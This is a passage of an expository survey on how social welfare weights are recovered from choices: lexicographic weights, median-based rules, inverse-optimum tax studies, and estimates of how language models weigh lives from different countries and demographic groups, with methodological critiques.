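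Che and colleagues solve this problem by applying weights in rounds. In the first round, the planner uses weights of 1:0 and keeps every option that gives person 1 a utility of 1. In the second, the planner applies weights of 1:1 to the remaining options and selects (1, 1). In general, the set of people with positive weights must grow from round to round until it includes everyone. Che and colleagues prove that an outcome in a closed, convex set is efficient if and only if it survives some finite sequence of such rounds.

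A single round is enough if the weights can be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. If person 1 has weight 1 and person 2 has an infinitesimal weight ε, person 1's loss of 0.005 in moving from (1, 1) to (0.995, 1.1) outweighs ε times person 2's gain of 0.1, so the rule prefers (1, 1). The rule also prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0.3), because person 1's utility is the same in both and person 2's is higher in (1, 1).

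These weights are fixed in that they don't depend on people's utilities, so the planner passes the test of raising one person's utility in both options but fails continuity. The planner prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0.9), but taking any amount from person 1 in the first option, however small, reverses the preference. If the observer uses bisection to find how large a gain to person 2 makes up for a loss to person 1, the lower bound on person 1's relative weight keeps doubling. After any finite number of questions, the answers still fit a very large ordinary weight.

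Some institutions apply weights in sequence. Che and colleagues mention campus housing at Columbia University, where groups of students take turns choosing a suite. Each group chooses from what earlier groups have left, so the earlier groups' preferences have absolute priority over its own.

Infinitesimal weights are never needed to explain a choice from lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. The expected utilities of these lotteries form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and Che and colleagues show in a supplement to their paper that ordinary positive weights support every efficient point of it. Infinitesimal weights can be needed when options vary smoothly, as tax rates do. The supplement also shows that, when utilities are positive, a sequence of weighted products can select every efficient outcome and no others, so efficiency gives the observer no reason to prefer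 sums to products.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) proposes a version of utilitarianism in which the planner averages people's choices rather than their utilities. Suppose 90% of people in the north of a town would choose a library over a park, and 30% of people in the south would. If the planner gives the two districts equal weights, it chooses the library with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the planner instead chooses the library 75% of the time, an observer can infer that the north has a weight of 0.75.

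Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey derive this rule from a Pareto condition on choice probabilities. If every group's probabilities satisfy the same linear inequality, the planner's probabilities must satisfy it too. In the example, each district would choose the park at least 10% of the time, so the planner must as well. A planner who always builds the library violates the condition. If nobody is ever exactly indifferent, the condition holds if and only if the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities.

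The theorem also shows that a planner who satisfies the condition does not need different weights for different menus of options. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that if each menu has weights that fit it, then one list of weights fits every menu.

Weights on people's choices are not welfare weights. Suppose everyone in the town gains one unit of utility from their preferred project. A planner who adds utilities equally across two districts of the same size always builds the library. If people in the south gain three units instead, the same planner always builds the park. A planner who averages choices builds the library 60% of the time in both cases. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that their rule is equivalent to random dictatorship. They consider it an advantage that the planner doesn't have to compare how strongly people feel, since choices alone can't reveal this.

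The rule leads to a different way of judging distributions. Economists often value a price change by its compensating variation, the amount of money someone could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. It is negative for people whom the change makes worse off. If the compensating variations of five people are $10, $10, $10, −$20 and −$100, the mean is −$18 and the median is $10. A planner who adds up these amounts rejects the change, while one who goes by the median accepts it.

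Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that the median corresponds to a planner who averages everyone's choices equally. If everyone is charged the same amount for the change, the planner's chance of choosing it falls as the charge rises, and reaches one half when the charge equals the median. Other percentiles correspond to other thresholds, such as requiring a supermajority to change the status quo. If the planner weights groups unequally, the weights determine how many people in one group count as much as one person in another. For example, if tenants are 40% of the population and have 60% of the weight, making one tenant better off counts as much as making 2.25 non-tenants better off.

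In their application, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey re-examine Japan's limits on car exports to the United States in the 1980s. The limits caused an average loss of about $319 among American consumers who were likely to buy a car, but the median loss was zero to the nearest dollar. Most of these consumers lost little, which the average alone does not show.

An observer cannot recover welfare weights from a planner who follows the median. Increasing the largest loss in the five-person example from $100 to $10,000 does not change the planner's decision, so the planner does not trade off people's gains and losses at a fixed rate. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also prove that a natural extension of the median to lotteries violates the ordinary Pareto condition. Suppose each of three reforms gives a different one of three people $10 and costs the other two $1 each. The median is −$1 every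 time, so the planner rejects all three reforms. If the planner also rejects a lottery that gives each reform an equal chance, everyone forgoes an expected gain of about $2.67.

### Riskless weights and risky reforms

Even a planner with fixed weights for outcomes that are certain may not have a determinate ranking of risky ones. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer 2026) studies planners who value a risky policy at the amount that would be just as good if every group received it. This value depends only on the possible payoffs and their probabilities, and it never falls when the payoffs improve for every group. The value of two independent risks together is the sum of their separate values, so an unrelated risk doesn't change how the planner ranks two reforms.

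Whitmeyer proves that every such planner takes an average of many evaluations. Each evaluation uses a list of weights q to add up the groups' payoffs X, and then values the risky total with the formula

(1/a) log E[exp(a × q·X)].

Here q·X is the weighted total, E is the expected value, and a is negative for a risk-averse evaluation. When a is 0, the expected total replaces the formula. If a policy has no risk, a makes no difference, and the planner's ranking depends only on the average of the lists q. Riskless judgements therefore reveal the average weights but not how the weights vary.

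Suppose two planners both have riskless weights of ½ and ½ for two groups, and a is −1 for both. The first always uses weights of ½ and ½. The second averages two evaluations, one with weights of 1 and 0 and one with weights of 0 and 1. They value three reforms as follows.

| Payoffs to the two groups | Value when the planner combines the groups first | Value when the planner evaluates each group separately |
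|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) for certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), by coin toss | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| (¾, ¾) or (¼, ¼), by coin toss | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Whitmeyer uses the first two reforms to show that planners with the same riskless weights can disagree. The third reform, added here, sharpens the disagreement because the planners rank the two coin tosses in opposite order. The first planner dislikes risk to the total, and only the second coin toss puts the total at risk. The other planner dislikes risk to each group, and each group faces more risk in the first coin toss.

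This does not contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the payoffs need not be vNM utilities. If each group is as risk-averse about its own payoff as the second planner is, both groups prefer the certain reform to the first coin toss, so a planner who is indifferent between them violates the Pareto condition. If the payoffs are vNM utilities, both groups are indifferent, and the second planner violates the condition. The observer therefore needs to know how the groups feel about risk before using weights from riskless choices, such as those economists infer from tax systems, to predict how a planner will rank risky reforms.

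Riskless weights are enough to rank some risky reforms. Whitmeyer considers small risky reforms with the same expected weighted payoff, and planners who are risk-averse or risk-neutral. To a close approximation, all such planners with the same riskless weights agree that one reform is at least as good as another if and only if its weighted total has no greater variance under every list of weights that gives zero to each group whose riskless weight is zero. When the three reforms in the table are scaled down, the certain reform has no variance under any weights, so all these planners consider it at least as good as either coin toss. The first coin toss has lower variance than the second under equal weights but higher variance under weights of 1:0, so the riskless weights do not determine how those two rank.

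## Estimating group weights from tax policy and from language models' choices

Economists have recovered weights from many real tax systems. Income taxes affect nearly everyone, and governments keep detailed records of what people earn and pay. But taxes move money, so the weights inferred from them apply to dollars rather than utility.

### Dollar weights and utility weights

A person's dollar weight, g, is the social value of giving that person one more dollar. It combines the person's welfare weight, w, with their marginal utility, which is the utility that one more dollar adds:

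g = w × marginal utility.

Suppose two people have incomes of $20,000 and $100,000, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their income. The utility of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income, so it is five times as high for the poorer person. A planner who weights their utilities equally has dollar weights of 5:1. If the observer finds dollar weights of only 2:1, the poorer person's welfare weight is 2/5 of the richer person's, even though the planner would rather give a dollar to the poorer person.

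The result depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises.

| Marginal utility | Dollar weights if utilities count equally | What dollar weights of 2:1 imply |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every income | 1:1 | The poorer person's utility counts 2 times as much |
| Proportional to 1/√income | 2.24:1 | The richer person's utility counts 1.12 times as much |
| Proportional to 1/income (logarithmic utility) | 5:1 | The richer person's utility counts 2.5 times as much |
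| Proportional to 1/income² | 25:1 | The richer person's utility counts 12.5 times as much |

The planner makes the same choices in every row. Dollar weights are enough to predict which small tax reforms this planner will support, but an observer who wants to say whose utility counts more has to justify choosing one row over the others.

### The inverse-optimum method

In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees analysed how a government should set income taxes when people respond to them by earning more or less. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite Christiansen's 1977 work as an example of inverting this problem. The observer calculates the weights that would make the actual taxes the best, rather than calculating the best taxes from given weights.

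1. Assume that the tax system is optimal in the planner's eyes. No small reform that leaves revenue unchanged would then raise the weighted sum of people's gains and losses.
2. For each income group, estimate what the government would lose by giving the group a tax cut worth one dollar. If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would be exactly one dollar. The actual cost is higher if people respond by paying less tax or claiming more benefits, and lower if they respond by earning more and paying tax on it.
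3. Set each group's dollar weight in proportion to this cost. If a dollar of revenue did more social good in one group than in another, the planner would move money between them, and the tax system would not be optimal.

*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2014) applied the method to all US income tax returns from 2012. The returns showed how incomes and marginal tax rates vary together, and earlier studies supplied estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes. In the 2020 revision, a tax cut worth $1 to people with high incomes costs the government about $0.65, because they earn more when their marginal rates fall. Adding $1 to the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of it.

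Making high earners $1 worse off therefore raises only $0.65, which makes low earners about $0.57 better off (0.65/1.15). If the tax system is optimal, the planner must be indifferent to this small transfer, so the $1 loss and the $0.57 gain count equally. A dollar to low earners then has about 1.77 times the weight of a dollar to high earners. This ratio is again the revealed marginal rate of substitution, measured in dollars instead of 0–1 utility.

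Hendren finds that the shape of the income distribution alone implies weights generally above 1 for incomes below about $43,000 and below 1 for higher incomes. How strongly people respond to taxes determines how far the weights are from 1.

With logarithmic utility and incomes of $20,000 and $100,000, a ratio of 1.77 would mean that the richer person's utility counts about 2.8 times as much as the poorer person's, even though the ratio looks like a preference for the poor.

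Hendren mainly uses the weights to measure what redistribution costs, which doesn't require taxes to be optimal. The weights can therefore be good estimates of that cost even if they are poor estimates of anyone's values. From 1979 to 2012, US income grew by about $18,000 per household. Hendren estimates that if the tax system had spread this growth equally, each household would have gained about $15,000, because redistribution from rich to poor loses some of the money.

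### Negative weights for the rich

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, applied the method to France. They used people's incomes before and after taxes and benefits, along with their marginal tax rates, to work out which social welfare function would make those rates optimal. Under some plausible assumptions about how much people's work responds to taxes, the function gives the richest taxpayers negative weights, so it fails a basic requirement that a gain to anyone counts as good.

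A standard formula for optimal tax rates shows how this can happen. Solving it for the weights gives

G = 1 − [T/(1 − T)] × α × e,

where T is the marginal tax rate at a high income and G is the average dollar weight of people above that income, relative to the average for the whole population. The number α is higher when fewer people earn far more than that income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The table uses illustrative values of 60% for T and 2 for α.

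| Elasticity e | Relative dollar weight of high earners |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the tax rate that raises the most revenue from high earners is 50%. At 60%, cutting the rate would benefit high earners and leave the government with more money for everyone else. A planner who keeps the rate at 60% acts as if gains to high earners were bad. The planner may believe this, the legislature may have made a mistake, or the observer may have overestimated the elasticity.

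Negative weights are unusual. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* covers 17 EU countries and the United States, and uses the same data for incomes and for estimating elasticities. The recovered weights generally satisfy the Pareto condition, but not for the working poor in some countries with traditional social transfers.

### More detailed models of behaviour

Many European countries withdraw benefits quickly as people earn more, so a small tax change can make someone jump from part-time to full-time work instead of working slightly longer. A single elasticity describes such jumps badly. In *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System*, Isaak and Jessen (2024) therefore simulate how German households would respond to small tax cuts for different groups. For each tax cut, they calculate the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients per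 euro of cost to the government. If the tax system is optimal, a group's dollar weight is inversely proportional to this value.

They find that Germany's system is optimal if society values an extra euro for the poorest tenth of the population three times as much as one for people in the middle. Couples have substantially higher weights than singles at low and medium incomes. The February 2026 version, *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, describes a model in which couples decide jointly how much to work, and people may stop working, switch between jobs with different hours, or work less because they have become richer.

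Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, extend the method to taxes that depend on more than one characteristic, to people who do not adjust smoothly, and to taxes that affect wages or third parties. They show numerically that these complications can meaningfully change the recovered weights.

Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, recover weights from several policies at once: taxes on capital, consumption and labour, and public debt. They conclude that France gives more weight to people with low incomes and that the United States gives more weight to people with high incomes. The US result does not necessarily conflict with Hendren's, because a planner can give the rich a lower weight per dollar but a higher weight per unit of welfare, as in the example with incomes of $20,000 and $100,000.

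In *World Trading System For Whom*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2026) estimate these weights from tariffs. They find that, on average, countries value a transfer to foreigners 25% less than a transfer to their own residents. Countries that give foreigners higher weights also tend to receive higher weights from them. This could reflect goodwill, but it could also reflect bargaining, since a government may lower its tariffs only because another has agreed to do the same.

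### Testing whether taxes are optimal

The inverse-optimum method can produce weights whether or not anyone designed the tax system to maximize a weighted sum. Bergstrom and Dodds show that the recovered weights can be used to check whether a tax system is Pareto efficient, and to find improvements if it isn't. A negative weight is therefore evidence against the system being optimal for any planner who satisfies the Pareto condition. Positive weights are weak evidence that the system is optimal, because some set of weights fits almost any efficient choice.

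A stronger test is whether the weights stay the same when circumstances change. Suppose the top tax rate is 40% and the elasticity is 0.3. As top incomes pull further ahead, α falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If the legislature keeps the rate at 40%, the formula implies that the relative dollar weight of high earners has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. Voters may have come to care more about the rich, or the legislature may have failed to act.

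*Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* carries out such a test for 1979 to 2010. It argues from the results that either the recovered weights have less moral significance than the method's users hope, or some assumptions economists routinely make about welfare are wrong. One explanation it considers is that the political system fails to reflect society's preferences.

The weights also depend on what legislators believed. Suppose they chose the 40% rate when α was 2, believing that the elasticity was 0.1. Their relative weight for high earners was then about 0.87. An observer who uses the correct elasticity of 0.3 will infer a weight of 0.6 and mistake the legislators' error about behaviour for an ethical judgement. Börgers and Choo exclude such cases by requiring that the planner know people's preferences, but a real legislature may not meet that requirement.

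Another way to test the assumption is to ask citizens directly. In *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, Rodemeier and Sun gave Americans real-money choices about transfers between richer and poorer people. People across the political spectrum showed strong concern for the poor. Combined with estimates of how taxes affect incomes, their choices imply tax rates far more progressive than those in existing political agendas.

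Rodemeier and Sun attribute the gap to people's dislike of government redistribution. Liberals worry that the government will misuse the money, and conservatives object to coercion and defend property rights. If this explanation is right, the low weight that US taxes seem to give the poor partly reflects attitudes to taxation itself, and the transfer experiments are a better measure than the tax code of how much Americans think the poor should count.

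### When dollar weights depend on more than utility

A weighted sum of utilities cannot account for objections to coercion or to the misuse of funds. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, tried to include such concerns by assigning dollar weights directly. A person's weight may depend, for example, on how much tax they pay or on how much they would have worked without taxes. A tax system is then optimal if no small budget-neutral reform can increase the weighted sum of people's monetary gains and losses.

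Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that this freedom can lead to inconsistent rankings of tax policies. In Sher's example, a country has three regions, East, Interior and West, with equal populations. People consume their earnings minus tax, and earning z units takes effort worth z²/2 units of consumption. Someone who keeps every extra unit earns 1, and someone who faces a marginal tax rate of 100% earns nothing. The weights are "libertarian", which here means that a person's dollar weight rises with the tax they pay.

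| | East | Interior | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid under policy A | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Tax paid under policy B | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| Net benefit under either policy | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Under policy A, people in the East each pay a fixed tax of ½. They earn 1 and spend effort worth ½, which leaves a net benefit of 0. People in the Interior face a tax rate of 100%, so they don't work and also have a net benefit of 0. Policy B swaps the two regions' taxes. Both policies raise the same revenue.

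Sher considers a small transfer from everyone in the East to everyone in the West, and derives a cycle:

1. Policy A is better than A with the transfer, because people in the East pay more tax under A than people in the West do, so their dollars count for more.
2. A with the transfer is exactly as good as B with the transfer. The government can move gradually from one to the other without anyone gaining or losing, so there is nothing for the weights to count.
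3. B with the transfer is better than B, because people in the East now pay less tax than people in the West.
4. B is exactly as good as A, for the same reason as in step 2.

Policy A is therefore better than itself. Weights that depended only on people's utility would avoid the cycle, because everyone has the same utility under A and B. The transfer would then be good under both policies or bad under both.

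Sher's theorem shows that the example is typical. The weights are consistent with some ranking of tax policies if and only if each person's weight is the same whenever their marginal utility is the same. Weights that meet this condition come from a sum of suitably chosen utility functions, so the new approach adds nothing to the old one. The proof assumes that effort has a fixed cost in consumption, as in the example, but Sher conjectures that the result is more general. The cycles can arise even among policies very close to the existing one.

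A defender of generalized weights might reply that the weights are needed only for judging reforms to the existing system, which doesn't require ranking all policies. Sher answers that if a reform is desirable, the government has to examine the new system too, and successive reforms could lead back to a system it had already replaced.

The theorem implies that weights estimated from surveys can misrepresent the people surveyed. Suppose someone ranks tax policies consistently but cares about liberty as well as utility. If an observer describes this person with libertarian weights, some of the judgements those weights imply must contradict the person's own. Sher proposes giving up the Pareto condition instead, so that a planner can accept a small loss for everyone in exchange for less coercion. No list of welfare weights can represent such a planner, just as none can represent the planner who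 added a bonus for preserving the old church.

### Exchange rates between lives

A legislature passes few tax laws, but a large language model can answer thousands of questions about whom to help. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used such answers to estimate how language models value the lives of people from different countries.

1. They described two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or a different number from another, and required the language model to name the one it preferred. They asked each question in both orders and repeated it, which gave a probability for each answer.
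2. They treated each outcome's utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)], where Φ turns a difference of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. They chose the values of μ and σ that best fitted the answers.
3. For each country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people.
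4. They used the curves to find how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another.

About ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. American lives ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues call such biases deeply ingrained, and note that if someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it prefers one country's people, the answer may be no.

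The largest models gave mostly consistent answers. Across a broad set of 500 outcomes, the probability that they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, as the vNM axioms require.

But an exchange rate of ten does not imply a welfare weight of ten. If a planner gave every life in a country the same fixed weight, that country's utility would rise in a straight line with the number of lives saved. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 lives to 200 adds the same utility as going from one to two. If the Japanese and American curves have the same slope a, saving a 101st person adds the same utility in both countries, even though one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives.

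### Rewording the question

The original question mentions only the people saved in each option. It does not say that choosing one group means letting the other die, so a language model could treat it as a question about which piece of news is better. In a public discussion of the study, a reader reported rerunning the experiment with both the original wording and a new wording that also stated who would die in each option. GPT-4o's answers implied that 6.2 American lives were worth one Japanese life under the original wording, and 1.7 under the new wording. For religion, the number of Christian lives worth one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

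The order of the countries tested did not change. Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese lives, and Japanese lives above American ones. This suggests that the ranking in GPT-4o's answers is fairly stable, but that the size of the differences depends on the question.

The study's first author replied that the team meant the question to be about the state of the world that each piece of news implies, and that a question with different losses describes different states. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the conclusion about lives. For example, news that someone has survived an illness may also imply something about a country's hospitals. The original questions specified that the people would otherwise die, to limit such inferences, but this can't rule out all of them.

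The first author also reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering, and compared the two kinds of answers to fast and slow thinking in people. Someone predicting how a model would advise a hospital should give the reasoned answers more weight, if the model would reason there too. The quick answers may be more relevant if a company uses the model to make many small decisions without reasoning.

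### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the forced choice had created the differences. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, using every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons.

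Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their results do not directly replace the figure of ten. They interpret neutral answers as valuing lives equally, which is plausible, but a neutral answer can also be a refusal to compare lives. Questions with unequal numbers of people would help to distinguish the two. Someone who values lives equally should prefer saving ten people from one country to saving one from another, while someone who refuses to compare lives will stay neutral.

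Forcing a choice does not necessarily create a false preference. If a language model is indifferent and always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and the exchange rate is 1. If it breaks ties in favour of one country, it will appear to prefer that country when the numbers of lives are equal. But one extra life on the other side should reverse the choice, so the exchange rate should still be close to 1. Tie-breaking alone therefore can't explain a rate of 10, and the rewording test is the more serious challenge to that figure.

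### How a slight preference becomes a large exchange rate

An exchange rate depends on how strongly nationality affects the answers compared with the number of lives. Suppose a language model chooses to save one Japanese person over one American 60% of the time, and all outcomes have the same random variation. The table shows how the exchange rate implied by a logarithmic curve varies with how often the model chooses to save two people over one from the same country.

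| Chance of choosing two people over one | American lives worth one Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 53% | 10.3 |
| 60% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.15 |

The slight preference for the Japanese person is the same in every row. In the first row, the number of lives barely affects the answers, so it takes about ten Americans to offset that preference. A model that usually responds to the number of lives would need a much stronger preference to produce the same rate. Anyone who reports a rate of ten should therefore also report how the model chooses between different numbers of people from one country.

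Noise that affects every answer equally does less harm. If it halves the effects of both nationality and numbers, the exchange rate stays the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models (2026)* makes a similar point about a model of choice with weights on material gain, the environment and inequality. Choices reveal only the ratios of these weights, as with welfare weights, and the ratios serve as exchange rates.

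The same paper summarizes its exchange rates with medians because their estimated distributions are skewed and have no upper limit. The table shows how much a small estimation error can change a rate. If the true chance of choosing two people over one is 53%, the exchange rate is about 10, but an estimate of 52% raises it to about 33 and an estimate of 54% lowers it to about 6.

The set of comparisons can matter too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the one Mazeika and colleagues used but assumes a different noise distribution. With unlimited data, its scores rank options by how often each one wins against a randomly drawn option. The choice of comparisons can change this ranking unless a single utility function explains all the answers.

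Suppose x beats y 60% of the time and beats z 60% of the time, while y beats z 90% of the time. If x and y are the only options, x has the higher score. If z is included and all three options are equally common, y wins 60% of its comparisons and x wins 57%, counting a comparison of an option with itself as a tie. The observer would now rank y above x, although the answers about x and y have not changed.

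### Measurements from 2026

Rates for GPT-4o may not describe the models that people use at the end of 2026, many of which reason before they answer. Studies published in 2026 cover other models but address different questions.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 language models prioritize 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When models could answer that two values were equally important or that it depended on the situation, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, which forced choices would have hidden.

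The remaining answers were still informative. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in detailed moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the stated comparisons and excluded those answers from the ranking. The model's firm preferences predicted its choices, and forced answers about close comparisons had mostly added noise. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained for a reliable ranking.

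Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, fitted utilities to the choices of three fairly small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The choices concerned 15 groups defined by race, gender or both, and eight areas of policy. All three models ranked marginalized groups highest and dominant groups lowest. This ranking was present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions, but that training made the differences several times larger.

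Sainath also found that the effects of race and gender are not additive. Adding the two separately measured gaps overestimates the largest gap between combined groups by 26–40%. For example, if the gaps are 1.0 for race and 0.5 for gender, the predicted gap is 1.5, but the measured gap might be only 1.1. An observer therefore can't infer how a model treats Black women, for instance, from separate results for Black people and for women. This finding does not contradict the additivity of coalition weights, which concerns disjoint groups of people.

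*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent (2026)* checks whether different kinds of questions lead to the same utilities. The researchers describe a person's preferences to a language model and ask about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms with listed prices. An offer's utility is the item's dollar value to the person minus its price. Assuming dollar values can represent the person's preferences, if no set of values can reproduce the average answers to all the questions, at least one type of question must give a wrong value somewhere. The answers fail this test, as the title indicates. Answers that pass it could still be consistently wrong about what the person wants.

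## What recovered weights show about fairness

Someone who says that a rule weights everyone equally may mean any of four things:

- Names do not matter. If two people trade places, preferences included, the planner's judgements about them trade places too.
- Everyone's full range of utility counts the same. Moving a person from their worst alternative to their best has the same social value for everyone.
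- Every unit of welfare counts the same, whoever receives it.
- Every group counts in proportion to its size.

The planner with weights of 2, 1 and 1 shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose we can measure welfare directly, and going from the worst alternative to the best is worth 10 units to person 1 but 5 each to persons 2 and 3. The planner counts person 1's full range double, yet gives a unit of welfare the same weight, 0.2, for all three people (2/10, 1/5 and 1/5). If the planner would give a weight of 2 to anyone with as much at stake, the weights also don't depend on who the people are. A relative utilitarian choosing for the same people counts everyone's full range equally, but gives a unit of person 1's welfare half the weight of a unit of anyone else's.

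Indifference to names is compatible with a good deal of discrimination, as the paternalistic planner showed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Giving Ann level w and Bob level v must then be as good as the reverse, so

u_Ann(w) + u_Bob(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Bob(w).

Bob's utility therefore differs from Ann's by the same amount at every level of well-being, so the planner can use one utility function for both. That function may still be curved, as in the earlier example where utility is the square root of well-being. If it is curved, the planner is impartial between people but does not count every unit of well-being equally.

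### Weight per head

Claims about groups need two figures, the coalition weight and the weight per head (the coalition weight divided by the number of members). The figures for the running example, on the 0–1 scale, are as follows.

| Group | Share of population | Share of total weight | Weight per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Persons 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Persons 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
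| Person 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

Person 1 has the same weight as persons 2 and 3 together. Someone who reported only coalition weights could call this equal treatment of two groups, although each member of the larger group counts half as much as person 1.

Weight per head can also mislead, because an average hides differences within a group. Suppose persons 1 and 2 live in the east of a town and person 3 lives in the west. Persons 2 and 3 have the same weight, but easterners have 50% more weight per head than westerners because person 1 has twice as much weight as either of them.

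Two groups can have the same average weight but very different individual weights. Suppose the two residents of one district have weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and the two residents of another have weights of 1 each. Both districts have a total weight of 2, or 1 per head. If a reform raises one resident's utility by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.8, the planner rejects it in the second district, since 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the first district, the planner approves it if the resident with weight 1.8 gains, since 1.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. A report on groups should therefore give the spread of individual weights wherever the observer can find it.

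### Voting weights

A constitution that gives some citizens more voting weight per head may still aim to count everyone equally. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, studies committees in which each group votes internally and its representative then casts a weighted vote. Welfare is the number of people who like the result minus the number who dislike it, so each person counts equally. If the groups' percentage margins vary independently and follow the same symmetric distribution, voting weights proportional to population maximize expected welfare. But Kikuchi notes that an earlier result by Barberà and Jackson, which uses a different assumption about preferences, supports weights proportional to the square root of population.

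A country with one district of 10,000 people and three of 2,500 shows why. If neighbours tend to agree, percentage margins are similar everywhere, so the large district's margin in votes is typically four times a small one's. The best weights are then 4, 1, 1 and 1, so the large district always wins. If everyone instead votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, the average margin is about 80 votes in the large district and 40 in each small one. The best weights are then 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the three small districts can outvote the large one. Residents of the small districts have twice as much voting weight per head as those of the large one, although the designer cares equally about everyone.

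Kikuchi measures proportionality by the cosine of the angle between the list of voting weights and the list of populations, which equals 1 when the two are exactly proportional. When there are many groups and the assumption that favours proportional weights holds, a higher cosine means a better distribution of welfare. If each group splits its weight in line with its members' votes, the chance that most people dislike the result is close to arccos(cosine)/π, which is 0 for a cosine of 1 and about 20% for 0.8. The cosine doesn't show which groups the weights favour, so it can't replace the figures per head.

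### Giving outsiders less weight

Governments often give outsiders less weight, as in the estimates from tariffs. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) distinguish a value function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, from an objective function, which guides what someone does. Such weights might describe either. A council may believe that everyone's utility matters equally, yet act on lower weights for outsiders because equal weights would require more sacrifice than it is willing to make. An observer who infers weights from the council's decisions recovers those in its objective function.

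Blackorby and colleagues show that moving those weights towards equality can make decisions worse when there are three or more groups. For example, a council might give its own residents a weight of 1, a neighbouring town 0.2 and a distant region 0.1.

| | Residents | Neighbouring town | Distant region | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Project B | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

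The council prefers A, by 11 to 10. If it raises the neighbouring town's weight to 0.5, it prefers B, by 11.5 to 11, and total utility falls from 20 to 14. Even a council that cared only about its own residents would have chosen A. Giving the neighbours more weight leads the council to an option that is worse for people whom it barely counts. With only two groups, raising the outsiders' weight never lowers the total.

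Blackorby and colleagues suggest describing limited altruism with a floor instead of weights, so that the council maximizes the unweighted total as long as its residents keep some minimum. The two descriptions are equivalent in a single decision with two groups, but a series of decisions can distinguish them. Suppose the floor is 9. The council chooses 9 for residents and 4 for outsiders over 8 and 20, as if outsiders had less than 1/16 of residents' weight. It also chooses 9 and 4 over 10 and 2, as if they had more than half. No fixed weights fit both choices. An observer who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that the council holds outsiders in contempt, when it only limits how much residents sacrifice.

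### Equal weights and unequal lives

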